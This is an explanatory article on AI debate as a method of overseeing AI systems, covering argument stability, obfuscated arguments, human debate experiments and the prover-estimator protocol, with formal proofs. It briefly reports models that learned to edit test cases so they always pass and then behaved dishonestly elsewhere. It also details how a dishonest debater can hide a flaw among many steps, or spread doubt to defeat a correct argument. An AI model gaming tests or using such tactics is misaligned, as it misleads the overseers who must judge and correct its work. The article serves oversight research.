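# Argument stability as a condition for sound AI debate

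## What is AI debate, and what goes wrong when nobody can find the flaw in an argument?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question, a weaker judge (usually a person) decides between them, and training rewards the winner. Its proponents hope that honest arguments will win often enough for the systems to learn honesty. Argument stability is the condition, roughly, that small errors in the parts of an argument cannot overturn its conclusion. Theorists arrived at this condition because of a problem that surfaced in 2019 and 2020, when people playing the debaters discovered they could build arguments whose flaws nobody could find.

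Training an AI requires some signal of which outputs are good. In the board game Go, the rules provide that signal, but for much other work a person has to. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that proposed debate, sorts such work by how hard it is to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. Answers are harder still to supervise when their flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, and criticisms of those answers may also have subtle flaws.

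*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many choices between plausible options and follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. The effects of bad supervision can also spread to other tasks. In slightly misconfigured training environments, models have learned to edit test cases so that they always pass, and some then behaved dishonestly in tasks unrelated to code.

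### From a large claim to one small question

Suppose an AI system, Alice, has written a large software change and claims it is correct. A second system, Bob, disputes this, and the judge is a programmer with little time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows a dispute of this kind to its end. Bob says a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library does not behave as Alice claims. She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the change.

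Alice's claim about the whole change rests on smaller claims, or subclaims, such as that the new functions return the right values and that the older code that calls them still works. Each subclaim rests on further subclaims, and breaking claims up in this way is called decomposition. Its width q is the number of subclaims under each claim and its depth d is the number of levels, so a full decomposition ends in q^d small questions. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, there are a million questions. Both sides agree at the start on an aggregator, a rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. For the software change, the natural rule is that every subclaim must hold. For a claim about what a scientific literature supports, a majority of the studies might be enough.

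Recursive debate follows a single path through this tree. Alice states her subclaims with their answers, Bob names the one he thinks is false, Alice breaks that one down, and after d rounds the judge settles one small question. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting the primes below a very large number. Alice gives the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that number. Irving and colleagues say debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

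To prove anything about such a game, theorists need a model of the judge. They represent human judgment with an oracle, the term in complexity theory for a black box that answers a question in one step. The debaters and the judge's procedure can ask this human-judgment oracle single yes-or-no questions, but they cannot see how it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems on checking one powerful prover's work with little computation fail once the work includes calls to a black box. They get around this by making two provers compete. Since human answers are slow and expensive, a good protocol asks for few of them.

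A debate protocol should guarantee both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater with a correct answer can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater with a wrong answer does not benefit. In the usual formal version, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. For the software change, completeness protects working code from a nitpicking reviewer, and soundness protects users from broken code. A judge can trivially achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything.

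Irving and colleagues proved that in recursive debate, with best play on both sides, a judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations reaches the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. A judge who only checks one system's answer is limited to problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. But the proof requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues observe that Bob must work out for himself which of Alice's subclaims is false, and that this may be far harder than it was for Alice to produce them.

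The small experiment in the 2018 paper did not test this weakness. Two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed, revealing six pixels between them. The judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% for random pixels. The game was simple enough for the debaters to play by plain search.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

A standard example from number theory shows why real debaters' limited computing power matters. The question is whether N is prime, where N is the product of two large random primes. Both debaters know that N is composite because they can run a fast test, such as the one by Miller and Rabin, but the test doesn't reveal N's factors.

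Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. Every composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides that range into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this, but he can't tell which one it is without knowing roughly where the factor lies, and he would have to factor N to choose correctly in every round. The RSA cryptosystem is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently. Alice can't do it either, but she doesn't need to, because she can divide the range without knowing where the factor is.

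Bob can guess. If N has 2,048 binary digits and Alice halves the interval each time, it takes about 1,024 rounds to get from her opening claim to a single candidate, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 2^1024. If he guesses wrong even once, the debate ends on a true statement, that a particular number does not divide N. The judge checks it correctly and Alice wins.

This is an obfuscated argument: both debaters know that it contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano explain that the judge cannot just side with the debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. The judge checks only a few steps, and almost every step of an obfuscated argument is right, so those few will probably look no different from the steps of a correct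 argument. In the software case, Alice might defend broken code with a thousand claims about separate functions, where one claim is false but neither she nor Bob can tell which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the primality example would defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in the short proof behind a primality test are easy to find, so failing to find one is evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that the number is prime. They worried about cases where the judge has no such way to tell a sound argument from a flawed one, and they had seen such cases in debates between people.

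### The human experiments

The debates began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe them in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a problem stood in for highly capable AI systems. One argued honestly for the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who lacked their knowledge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer within ten minutes more than 90% of the time.

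Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from their weak points. So the team imposed recursion on one claim at a time. The dishonest side then turned to ambiguity: "the iceberg's displacement" might or might not include the air bubble, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. Cross-examination seemed to help. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who does not know where the argument has gone since. (Human debaters had to approximate the copies, for instance by going back and replaying a round.)

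The next problem could not be fixed that way. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction the two distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that water would squirt farther from one pipe, and Barnes, arguing the honest side, could not say which step was wrong.

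By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had improved the rules and screened the judges, who had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater supports the false answer with a relevant subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim implies the answer, and repeats the process.

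In pure logic, a debater can defend a false statement F by choosing a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, depending on whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement that is equally likely to be true or false. For example, "A" becomes "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Only one of the resulting four statements is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

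Rejecting every long and delicate argument would not solve the problem, because the honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest argument trees had around 30 statements each, even with less than half of the tree filled in, and an error in any one of many of those statements could make the whole argument fail. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of such a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

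Their evidence is a set of worked cases from one kind of puzzle. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, the cases show that the problem also occurs outside cryptography, and that people can produce it in ordinary language without special tools.

The post also concluded that when debaters cannot reliably find flaws, a judge can trust an argument only if checking random places would expose a flaw in a wrong one. The later theory of stability starts from this conclusion. Barnes and Christiano say the condition can be met if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. For example, if a single flaw can ruin an argument of 1,000 steps, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. If it takes 200 flaws to overturn the conclusion, ten checks on a wrong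 argument have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. However, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough.

### Writing the whole argument out

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to give up recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented in 2024, Alice writes out the entire argument down to steps that a person can judge. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it with at most one question to the oracle, or a fixed number if human answers vary at random, however long the argument is. Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob, because the protocol assumes that he can predict a person's verdict on any single step, and going through all of them takes him little more computation than solving the problem did. The debaters have to do the extra work instead. For the software change, Alice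 would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, answering each possible objection in advance. For a decomposition of width q and depth d, the work grows as q^d, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the same protocol, gives the example of a model that has learned quick and reliable shortcuts from its training data. A justification in steps that people can judge might then be about as long as the training data.

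The post then returns to recursion. Alice writes a short argument in steps that an AI system can judge, and expands only the step that Bob challenges. This saves most of the writing, but some steps may now concern questions that neither debater can answer, which makes obfuscation possible again. Bob may be able to counter this by testing Alice. He multiplies two primes he has chosen, shows the product to a fresh copy of her, and catches her out if she denies a factor he knows is there. This works only where Bob can create problems that he knows the answers to and that look just like the disputed ones. The post describes a puzzle, built on a cryptographic hash function, for which he can't do this.

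Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion but changes Bob's task. He assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of having to name the false one. The tradeoff is that an honest Alice is guaranteed to win only when her argument is stable.

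## What does it mean for an argument to be stable?

The exact definition of stability now in use dates from July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their paper on prover-estimator debate. It assigns a number, ρ (rho), to each step of a decomposition, where a step is one claim and the subclaims directly beneath it. A smaller ρ means a more stable step.

Suppose a claim rests on q subclaims whose correct answers are z₁, …, z_q, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The aggregator M turns them into an answer M(z) for the claim. Now suppose that M receives unreliable answers Z₁, …, Z_q instead, which are random and may differ from the correct ones. The step is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such set of unreliable answers,

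P[Zᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every i implies P[M(Z) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

So if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. With ρ = 4, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim gives at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion.

The definition measures errors against the correct answers, regardless of what either debater believes, so ρ depends on the facts as well as the rule. For example, a majority vote over 99 studies has a small ρ if two thirds of them really support the claim and a large ρ if barely half do.

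The definition also limits only each subclaim's marginal probability of error, which is its chance of being wrong considered alone. It doesn't limit how errors in different subclaims are related. Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims to hold, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors always happen together, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time. If they are independent, it is wrong about 65% of the time. If exactly one of the ten is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, the conclusion is wrong every time.

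A useful definition has to cover that last case because obfuscated arguments have the same pattern. When one false statement is hidden among 1,024, the best estimate is that each statement is 99.9% likely to be true.

### Sensitive blocks

To find ρ for a particular step, we need to know which combinations of errors would change the conclusion. Complexity theorists already had a way to measure this from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. They treat a rule such as the aggregator as a function of a string of answers, each 0 or 1. A block is a set of positions in the string, and it is sensitive if flipping every answer in it changes the output.

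If a software change works only when all its parts work, each part is a sensitive block by itself. In a majority vote over 99 studies with 66 in favour, no single study is a sensitive block, but any 17 of the 66 form one, because losing them leaves 49, one short of a majority.

The block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap. For the 66 studies it is three: three separate groups of 17 use up 51 studies, and the 15 left over are too few for a fourth. Fractional block sensitivity lets the blocks overlap by giving each one a weight. Tal introduced it, and so, independently, did Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, according to Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*. Each sensitive block B receives a weight w_B of at least zero, and for any one subclaim, the blocks that contain it may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity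 is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B, subject to: for every subclaim i, the sum of w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknowns. If every block's weight has to be 0 or 1, no two chosen blocks can share a subclaim, and the program gives the ordinary block sensitivity, as *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) points out.

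The smallest example where the two measures differ has three studies, all supporting a claim, and a majority rule. Any two studies form a sensitive block. Two different pairs always share a study, so the block sensitivity is 1. But each of the three pairs can have a weight of ½. Each study then belongs to two pairs with a combined weight of 1, which is within the limit, and the total weight of the three pairs is 1.5.

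### Why this number is the smallest possible ρ

Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe in the appendix to the corrected paper that a step's fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers equals the smallest ρ for which the step is ρ-stable. This holds because a set of weights on blocks describes correlated errors.

Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Let the weight of each block B be the probability that B is exactly the set of wrong answers, divided by ε. A given subclaim is then wrong with probability ε times the total weight of the blocks containing it. This probability is at most ε, so that total weight is at most 1, and the weights satisfy the constraints of the linear program. The conclusion is wrong exactly when the set of wrong answers is a sensitive block, which happens with probability ε times the total weight of the sensitive blocks. That total is at most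 the program's optimum, so the optimum is a valid ρ.

No smaller number would work. Suppose that, under the best weights, exactly the answers in block B are wrong with probability ε times w_B, for each block B, and that every answer is correct otherwise. (ε must be small enough that these probabilities add up to at most 1.) Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability exactly ε times the optimum. In the three-study example with ε = 10%, each pair of studies fails together 5% of the time, so each study is wrong 10% of the time and the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

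### The dual: where to look for an error

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimum. Here the dual puts the weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise the sum of tᵢ over all subclaims, subject to: for every sensitive block B, the sum of tᵢ over the subclaims in B is at least 1.

As before, no weight may be negative. The two programs are useful together when working by hand, because the total of any permitted block weights is a lower bound on ρ and the total of any permitted subclaim weights is an upper bound. If the two totals match, both sets of weights are optimal and that total is ρ.

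Bob can also use the dual weights to look for an error. Suppose Alice's stated answers to her subclaims lead to a false conclusion. Her wrong answers must form a sensitive block, since correcting them would change the conclusion. Li and colleagues divide each tᵢ by the total to get a probability, and have Bob pick one subclaim at random with these probabilities. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong. Here ρ is the value at Alice's stated answers, which may differ from the value at the correct ones.

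ρ quantifies the robustness that Barnes and Christiano asked for in 2020. An argument of 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000 if a single flaw can ruin it, but ρ = 5 if ruining it takes 200 flaws.

Checking subclaims at random can take far less work than proving the conclusion. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (Ben-David, Hatami and Tal, 2016) explains the link through certificates, which are sets of answers that settle the output whatever the other answers are. A certificate must include at least one member of every sensitive block, because otherwise flipping a block it missed would change the output. The smallest certificate is therefore the solution to the dual when every weight must be 0 or 1. Certifying a majority among 99 studies requires confirming 50 of them. But if Alice says that 66 support her claim and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, and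 checking one at random exposes her about 26% of the time.

### Values of ρ for common rules

Take the rule that all q subclaims must hold, and suppose they do. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, and these blocks don't overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, which gives a total of q. In the dual, a weight of 1 on every subclaim satisfies the constraints and also totals q, so ρ = q.

The same dual weights are allowed under any rule, because every block contains at least one subclaim. So ρ is at most q for any step with q subclaims. If some combination of errors would change the conclusion, ρ is also at least 1, because that combination is a sensitive block and can have a weight of 1.

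The rule that at least one subclaim must hold reaches this lower limit whenever the claim is true. To overturn the conclusion, every true subclaim would have to be wrong at once. In the dual, we can put weight 1 on any one true subclaim and 0 on the rest, so ρ = 1. For example, a reviewer who says that a program has a bug and points to several is right if any one of them is real.

Rules that require at least k subclaims to hold fall between these two, and majority is the most familiar case. Li and colleagues work out a majority with two thirds in favour and discuss one with 50 of 99 in favour. A general formula covers both. The derivation below is not from the debate papers.

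Suppose m subclaims are true, with m ≥ k. To overturn the conclusion, at least m − k + 1 of them must be mistaken for false, and even more if some false subclaims are also mistaken for true. Every sensitive block therefore contains at least m − k + 1 true subclaims. In the dual, assign each true subclaim a weight of 1/(m − k + 1) and each false one a weight of 0. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is m/(m − k + 1).

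For the matching block weights, take every block of exactly m − k + 1 true subclaims, and give them all the same weight, chosen so that the blocks containing any one true subclaim add up to 1. Adding these sums over the m true subclaims gives m. But this counts each block m − k + 1 times, once for each of its members, so the blocks' total weight is m/(m − k + 1). The two totals agree, and

ρ = m/(m − k + 1).

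If the claim is false, then m < k, and k − m of the false subclaims must be mistaken for true ones. The same reasoning gives ρ = (q − m)/(k − m).

If two thirds of the subclaims are true under a majority rule, about a sixth of all the answers have to change to flip the result. That is a quarter of the true ones, so ρ is about 4 (for 66 out of 99, it is 66/17, or roughly 3.9). If only 50 out of 99 are true, a single error is enough and ρ is 50. The table gives further values for 99 subclaims.

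| Rule | True subclaims | Claim | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 99 | true | 1 | 99 |
| All must hold | 98 | false | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 99 | true | 50 | 1.98 |
| Majority | 66 | true | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 50 | true | 1 | 50 |
| Majority | 49 | false | 1 | 50 |
| At least one | 5 | true | 5 | 1 |
| At least one | 0 | false | 1 | 99 |

Five of these eight conclusions can each be overturned by a single error, yet their values of ρ range from 1 to 99. ρ is high when there are many different places where a small error would overturn the conclusion. When only 98 of 99 required parts work, the claim that they all work is false, and only a mistake about the one broken part could make it look true, so anyone checking the argument knows where to look.

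The table also shows why debate theorists use the value at particular answers. Complexity theorists often use the largest value over all possible inputs, which *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines as the fractional block sensitivity of the function itself. For a majority of 99, that value is 50, so using it would make a claim supported by 66 studies look as fragile as one supported by 50.

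Real arguments often combine rules. Suppose a claim about a medical treatment requires that the literature concerns the right kind of patient and that a majority of 99 studies support the claim. If the literature does concern the right patients and 66 studies support the claim, the relevance condition is a sensitive block by itself and adds 1 to the 3.9 from the majority, so ρ is about 4.9. The best way to check this argument is to examine the relevance condition about 20% of the time, although it is only one of 100 subclaims, and to examine a random one of the 66 supporting studies the rest of the time.

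Choosing evenly among all the subclaims can be worse. Li and colleagues compare their measure with a condition that Chen, Kalai and Xi used in 2026 for a related protocol, under which an outcome must survive errors in some fixed fraction of the answers. When this condition holds, choosing evenly gives an upper bound on ρ of about 1 divided by that fraction. For the two-thirds majority the bound is 6, because a sixth of all the answers have to change to alter the outcome. The true value of ρ is 4, because studies that Alice already concedes are against her don't need checking.

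### The definition of June 2025

The first version of the protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in June 2025, used a stricter condition called (ε,ρ)-stability. It put the subclaims in order and considered the probability that each one is true given the answers to those before it. Write pᵢ for these conditional probabilities when every answer is correct, and rᵢ for the altered ones. For a fixed ε and a ρ between 0 and 1, the condition was that

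|pᵢ − rᵢ| < ε for every i and all earlier answers implies |P_p[M = 1] − P_r[M = 1]| < ρε.

The main theorem sets ρ at one half, so each step of the argument must shrink errors. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the protocol, gives the example that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

Barnes objected in a comment on the post that this was a strong requirement. As Barnes read it, the parent claim's error had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. This ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunction or a proof in which every step has to be right. Even a claim that merely restated its one subclaim would fail, because its error would equal the subclaim's.

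The old condition was more lenient in another respect. It limited conditional probabilities, which kept errors from clustering. In the three-study example with ε = 10%, the second study would have less than a 10% chance of being wrong even if the first was wrong. The chance that two or more were wrong would then stay below 2.8%, within the 5% that a ρ of one half allowed. Under the new definition, pairs of studies can fail together, so the majority can be wrong 15% of the time.

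The change to marginal probabilities made it impossible to keep the requirement that errors shrink. When errors can be arbitrarily correlated, ρ is at least 1 for every step whose conclusion can be overturned, so a limit of one half would have excluded every argument of interest.

The main theorem of the June 2025 version contained an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in the July 2026 version, which also replaces the old definition of stability with the present one. The old guarantee for honest debaters covered only arguments that met the stability condition. Now every step has some ρ, which is at most q, and a larger ρ means the debate requires more resources. A conjunction of ten true subclaims, which the old condition excluded, has ρ = 10.

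Barnes had suggested something close to this in the same comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Barnes wrote that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that the important thing is how quickly exploring the tree yields evidence about which debater is dishonest.

The number of debates needed depends on the protocol. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, so the number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ^d. With six levels and ρ = 4 at every step, that probability is at least one in 4,096, however many subclaims each step has. With the same six levels but conjunctions of ten subclaims, it is only one in a million, and the tree has a million questions at the bottom.

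## Why does prover-estimator debate need stable arguments?

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob never has to locate a flaw, so Alice can no longer defeat him with an obfuscated argument. But a dishonest Bob can now raise vague doubts throughout a correct argument, and if the argument is unstable, a little doubt about each part is enough to discredit the whole.

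### The rules of the corrected protocol

Before a debate starts, whoever runs it chooses ρ, which sets how much instability in an argument the rewards can tolerate. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate with d levels then goes as follows.

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw comes out "true" with Bob's probability, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
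2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution for the subclaims, meaning a probability for every possible combination of true and false answers.
4. Another random draw picks one combination from Bob's distribution, and the aggregator turns it into an answer for the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns this answer minus Bob's earlier probability, times the weight of the round. If she said "too high", the sign flips. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
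5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue. It becomes the current claim, Bob's marginal probability for it becomes his earlier probability, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d rounds, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The weight is 1/ρ^d in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, so the human check at the end has a weight of 1. Alice has to supply her evidence for that check without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to the path the debate took.

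Step 4 checks Bob's probabilities for consistency. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his distribution over its subclaims implies an 80% chance. On average, Alice earns 0.5 times the weight if she said that 30% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high.

When all of Bob's estimates are correct, an honest Alice gets only the opening reward. With six levels and ρ = 4, a correct answer earns her 1/4^7, or 1/16,384.

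### How Bob can spread the blame

Suppose a claim is true and rests on ten true subclaims, all of which must hold. Bob gives the claim probability 0, and Alice says that is too low. If Bob then admitted that all ten subclaims were true, the aggregator would return "true" and Alice would earn the full weight of the round, which is ρ times the opening reward she missed.

So Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. The claim is false in every draw from this distribution, as Bob said, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. Each subclaim has a marginal probability of 0.9 of being true. Bob was completely wrong about the claim, but he is off by only 0.1 on any subclaim Alice can pursue.

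Bob can do this again at the next level. Alice pursues a subclaim to which he gave a probability of 0.9, and which depends on ten more. He says there is a 10% chance that exactly one of those ten is false, which gives each a probability of 0.99 and matches his earlier estimate. After six levels, his probability for the final question is off by one in a million. The human judge confirms that Alice is right, and her reward is one millionth. If ρ was 4, her reward against an honest Bob would have been about 60 times as large.

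Bob has a much harder time hiding a wrong answer in small errors when a claim rests on a majority with a wide margin. Suppose 66 of 99 studies really support a claim, but Bob says it is false. To pass the consistency check, he must make at least 17 of the 66 false in every draw. Even if he spreads these errors evenly, he gives each of the 66 studies a probability of about 0.74, which is off by 0.26. With a conjunction of 99 true subclaims, he would be off by only 0.01 on each.

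The table compares Alice's payoffs over six levels when every step has the same form and she always answers correctly.

| Form of every step | ρ used in the rewards | Payoff if Bob is honest | Payoff if Bob spreads the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must hold | 4 | 1/16,384 | 1/1,000,000 |
| All ten must hold | 10 | 1/10,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 4 | 1/16,384 | about 1/3,400 |

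Bob benefits from lying only in the first row, where the argument is less stable than the rewards allow for. Raising ρ to 10 removes his incentive to lie, but it also makes the reward for a correct answer very small. In the software example, Alice would do better to offer many overlapping tests, so that her case still holds if a few of them turn out to be weak.

### Why a stable argument is enough

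Bob could also mix tactics, for instance by lying a little in one round and more in the next. The completeness proof covers every such mixture. It assumes that Alice answers every claim correctly, says "too low" about true claims and "too high" about false ones, and always pursues the subclaim on which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.

Write ε_(d+1) for Bob's error on the opening claim and ε_k for his largest error on the subclaims in round k, where the rounds count down from d to 1. Compared with being honest, he gains or loses the following amounts on average:

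- In the opening draw, he gains ε_(d+1)/ρ^(d+1).
- In round k, he arrives with an error of ε_(k+1) on the current claim. Because the step is ρ-stable, errors of at most ε_k on the subclaims make the aggregator wrong with probability at most ρε_k. He gains at most (ρε_k − ε_(k+1))/ρ^k.
- In the human check, he loses ε_1.

With two levels, the total is at most

ε_3/ρ³ + (ρε_2 − ε_3)/ρ² + (ρε_1 − ε_2)/ρ − ε_1 = ε_3/ρ³ − ε_3/ρ².

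What Bob gains from his errors in one round, he loses in the next, and only the terms for his opening error are left. For any number of levels the sum is ε_(d+1) × (1/ρ^(d+1) − 1/ρ^d). This is negative whenever ρ is above 1 and Bob's opening estimate is wrong, so a lie about the opening claim costs him. (The paper prints the last term as +ε_0. This appears to be a slip, since the printed total follows only if the term is −ε_1.)

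The calculation also shows why the rewards grow by exactly ρ. Suppose ρ = 10 and a true claim rests on ten true subclaims. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0.5, then spreads the blame across the subclaims so that the claim is certain to fail. Alice had said "too low", so she loses half the weight of the round. But she can now challenge an error of 0.1 in a round with ten times the weight. If Bob tells the truth in that round, she earns the whole weight of the previous round, which is twice what she lost.

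This gives the completeness half of Theorem 6.1, the paper's main theorem. If Alice can answer every subclaim and every step is ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however much computing power he has. If each of these conditions holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds for all but a fraction 2γ.

### Why a wrong answer earns nothing

The other half of the theorem, soundness, does not require stability. A dishonest Alice can choose an unstable argument whose subclaims nobody can settle. Bob's defence relies on an idea from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020). A predictor gives each case a probability, and a tester sees either the real outcome or one drawn at random with that probability. The predictions are good enough if the tester, who in the debate is Alice, can't tell the difference.

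Suppose Alice claims, for each of ten intervals, that it contains no factor of the composite number that neither debater can factor. If Bob has no idea which claim is wrong, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 0.9 probability of being true.

He used the same distribution to attack the honest argument, but here it accurately describes what both debaters know. Suppose Alice picks an interval and says that 0.9 is too low. If a check settled that claim, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. She could do better only if she knew something about where the factor was. But when all ten subclaims are true, she gains 0.1 every time.

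Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a suitable Bob for every Alice. Their construction starts with estimates that treat all combinations of answers as equally likely. If some test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish these estimates from the truth, the construction adjusts them in the direction the test indicates, then repeats. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished Bob needs only a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because it compares the estimates with correct answers that nobody has, so training would still have to find a suitable Bob.

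The theorem measures Bob's computation by the size of a circuit that can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. For questions of length n and any small allowance η, there is a Bob of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) who keeps Alice's average payoff to at most

P[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to write out a probability for every combination of answers. With ten subclaims it is about a billion, and with 99 it is about 10^89. The bound is therefore useful only for decompositions with few subclaims, although these can be stable too. For example, a majority vote over nine subclaims with six in favour has ρ = 3.

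Instability can therefore deprive Alice of the reward for a true answer, but it doesn't let her gain by giving false ones. In the first row of the table, she could have earned 1/16,384 by agreeing with Bob that the true claim was false. But Bob adapts to Alice in training, and if she habitually gave wrong answers, he would do better to estimate honestly, which would leave her with almost nothing. Instability removes her incentive to be right, because a correct answer may earn hardly more than a wrong one.

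Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that her average payoff can show that training has worked. If it is close to 1/ρ^(d+1) against a well-trained Bob, nearly all her answers must be correct. A low payoff is harder to interpret, because she may be giving wrong answers or may lack stable arguments for correct ones.

### What the guarantee requires

Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves into a result about trained debaters. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice has to commit first, because the construction of Bob's estimates depends on how she plays. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Under the theorem, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at any such equilibrium, even an approximate one.

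For this result, the theorem requires that all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions have stable arguments. With ε = 1%, six levels and ρ = 4, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but only about one question in 1.6 million can lack a stable argument. The condition is this strict because the proof allows for large losses on the excluded questions, and a few such losses could cancel many rewards of 1/16,384.

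A larger ρ also increases the computation Bob needs. The theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1), so the bound on his size grows as ρ^(2(d+1)). Over six levels, raising ρ from 4 to 10 makes the bound about 370,000 times as large. In deep debates, the bound can be lower than the q^d size of the fully written-out argument only if ρ is below roughly the square root of q. For a conjunction of true subclaims, ρ equals q, which is far above that threshold.

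Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she might use, with the same probability of 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1). Irving explained in a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen that, without this requirement, one could make any argument stable by rewriting it in a highly redundant algebraic form. But Alice might be unable to answer the new subclaims.

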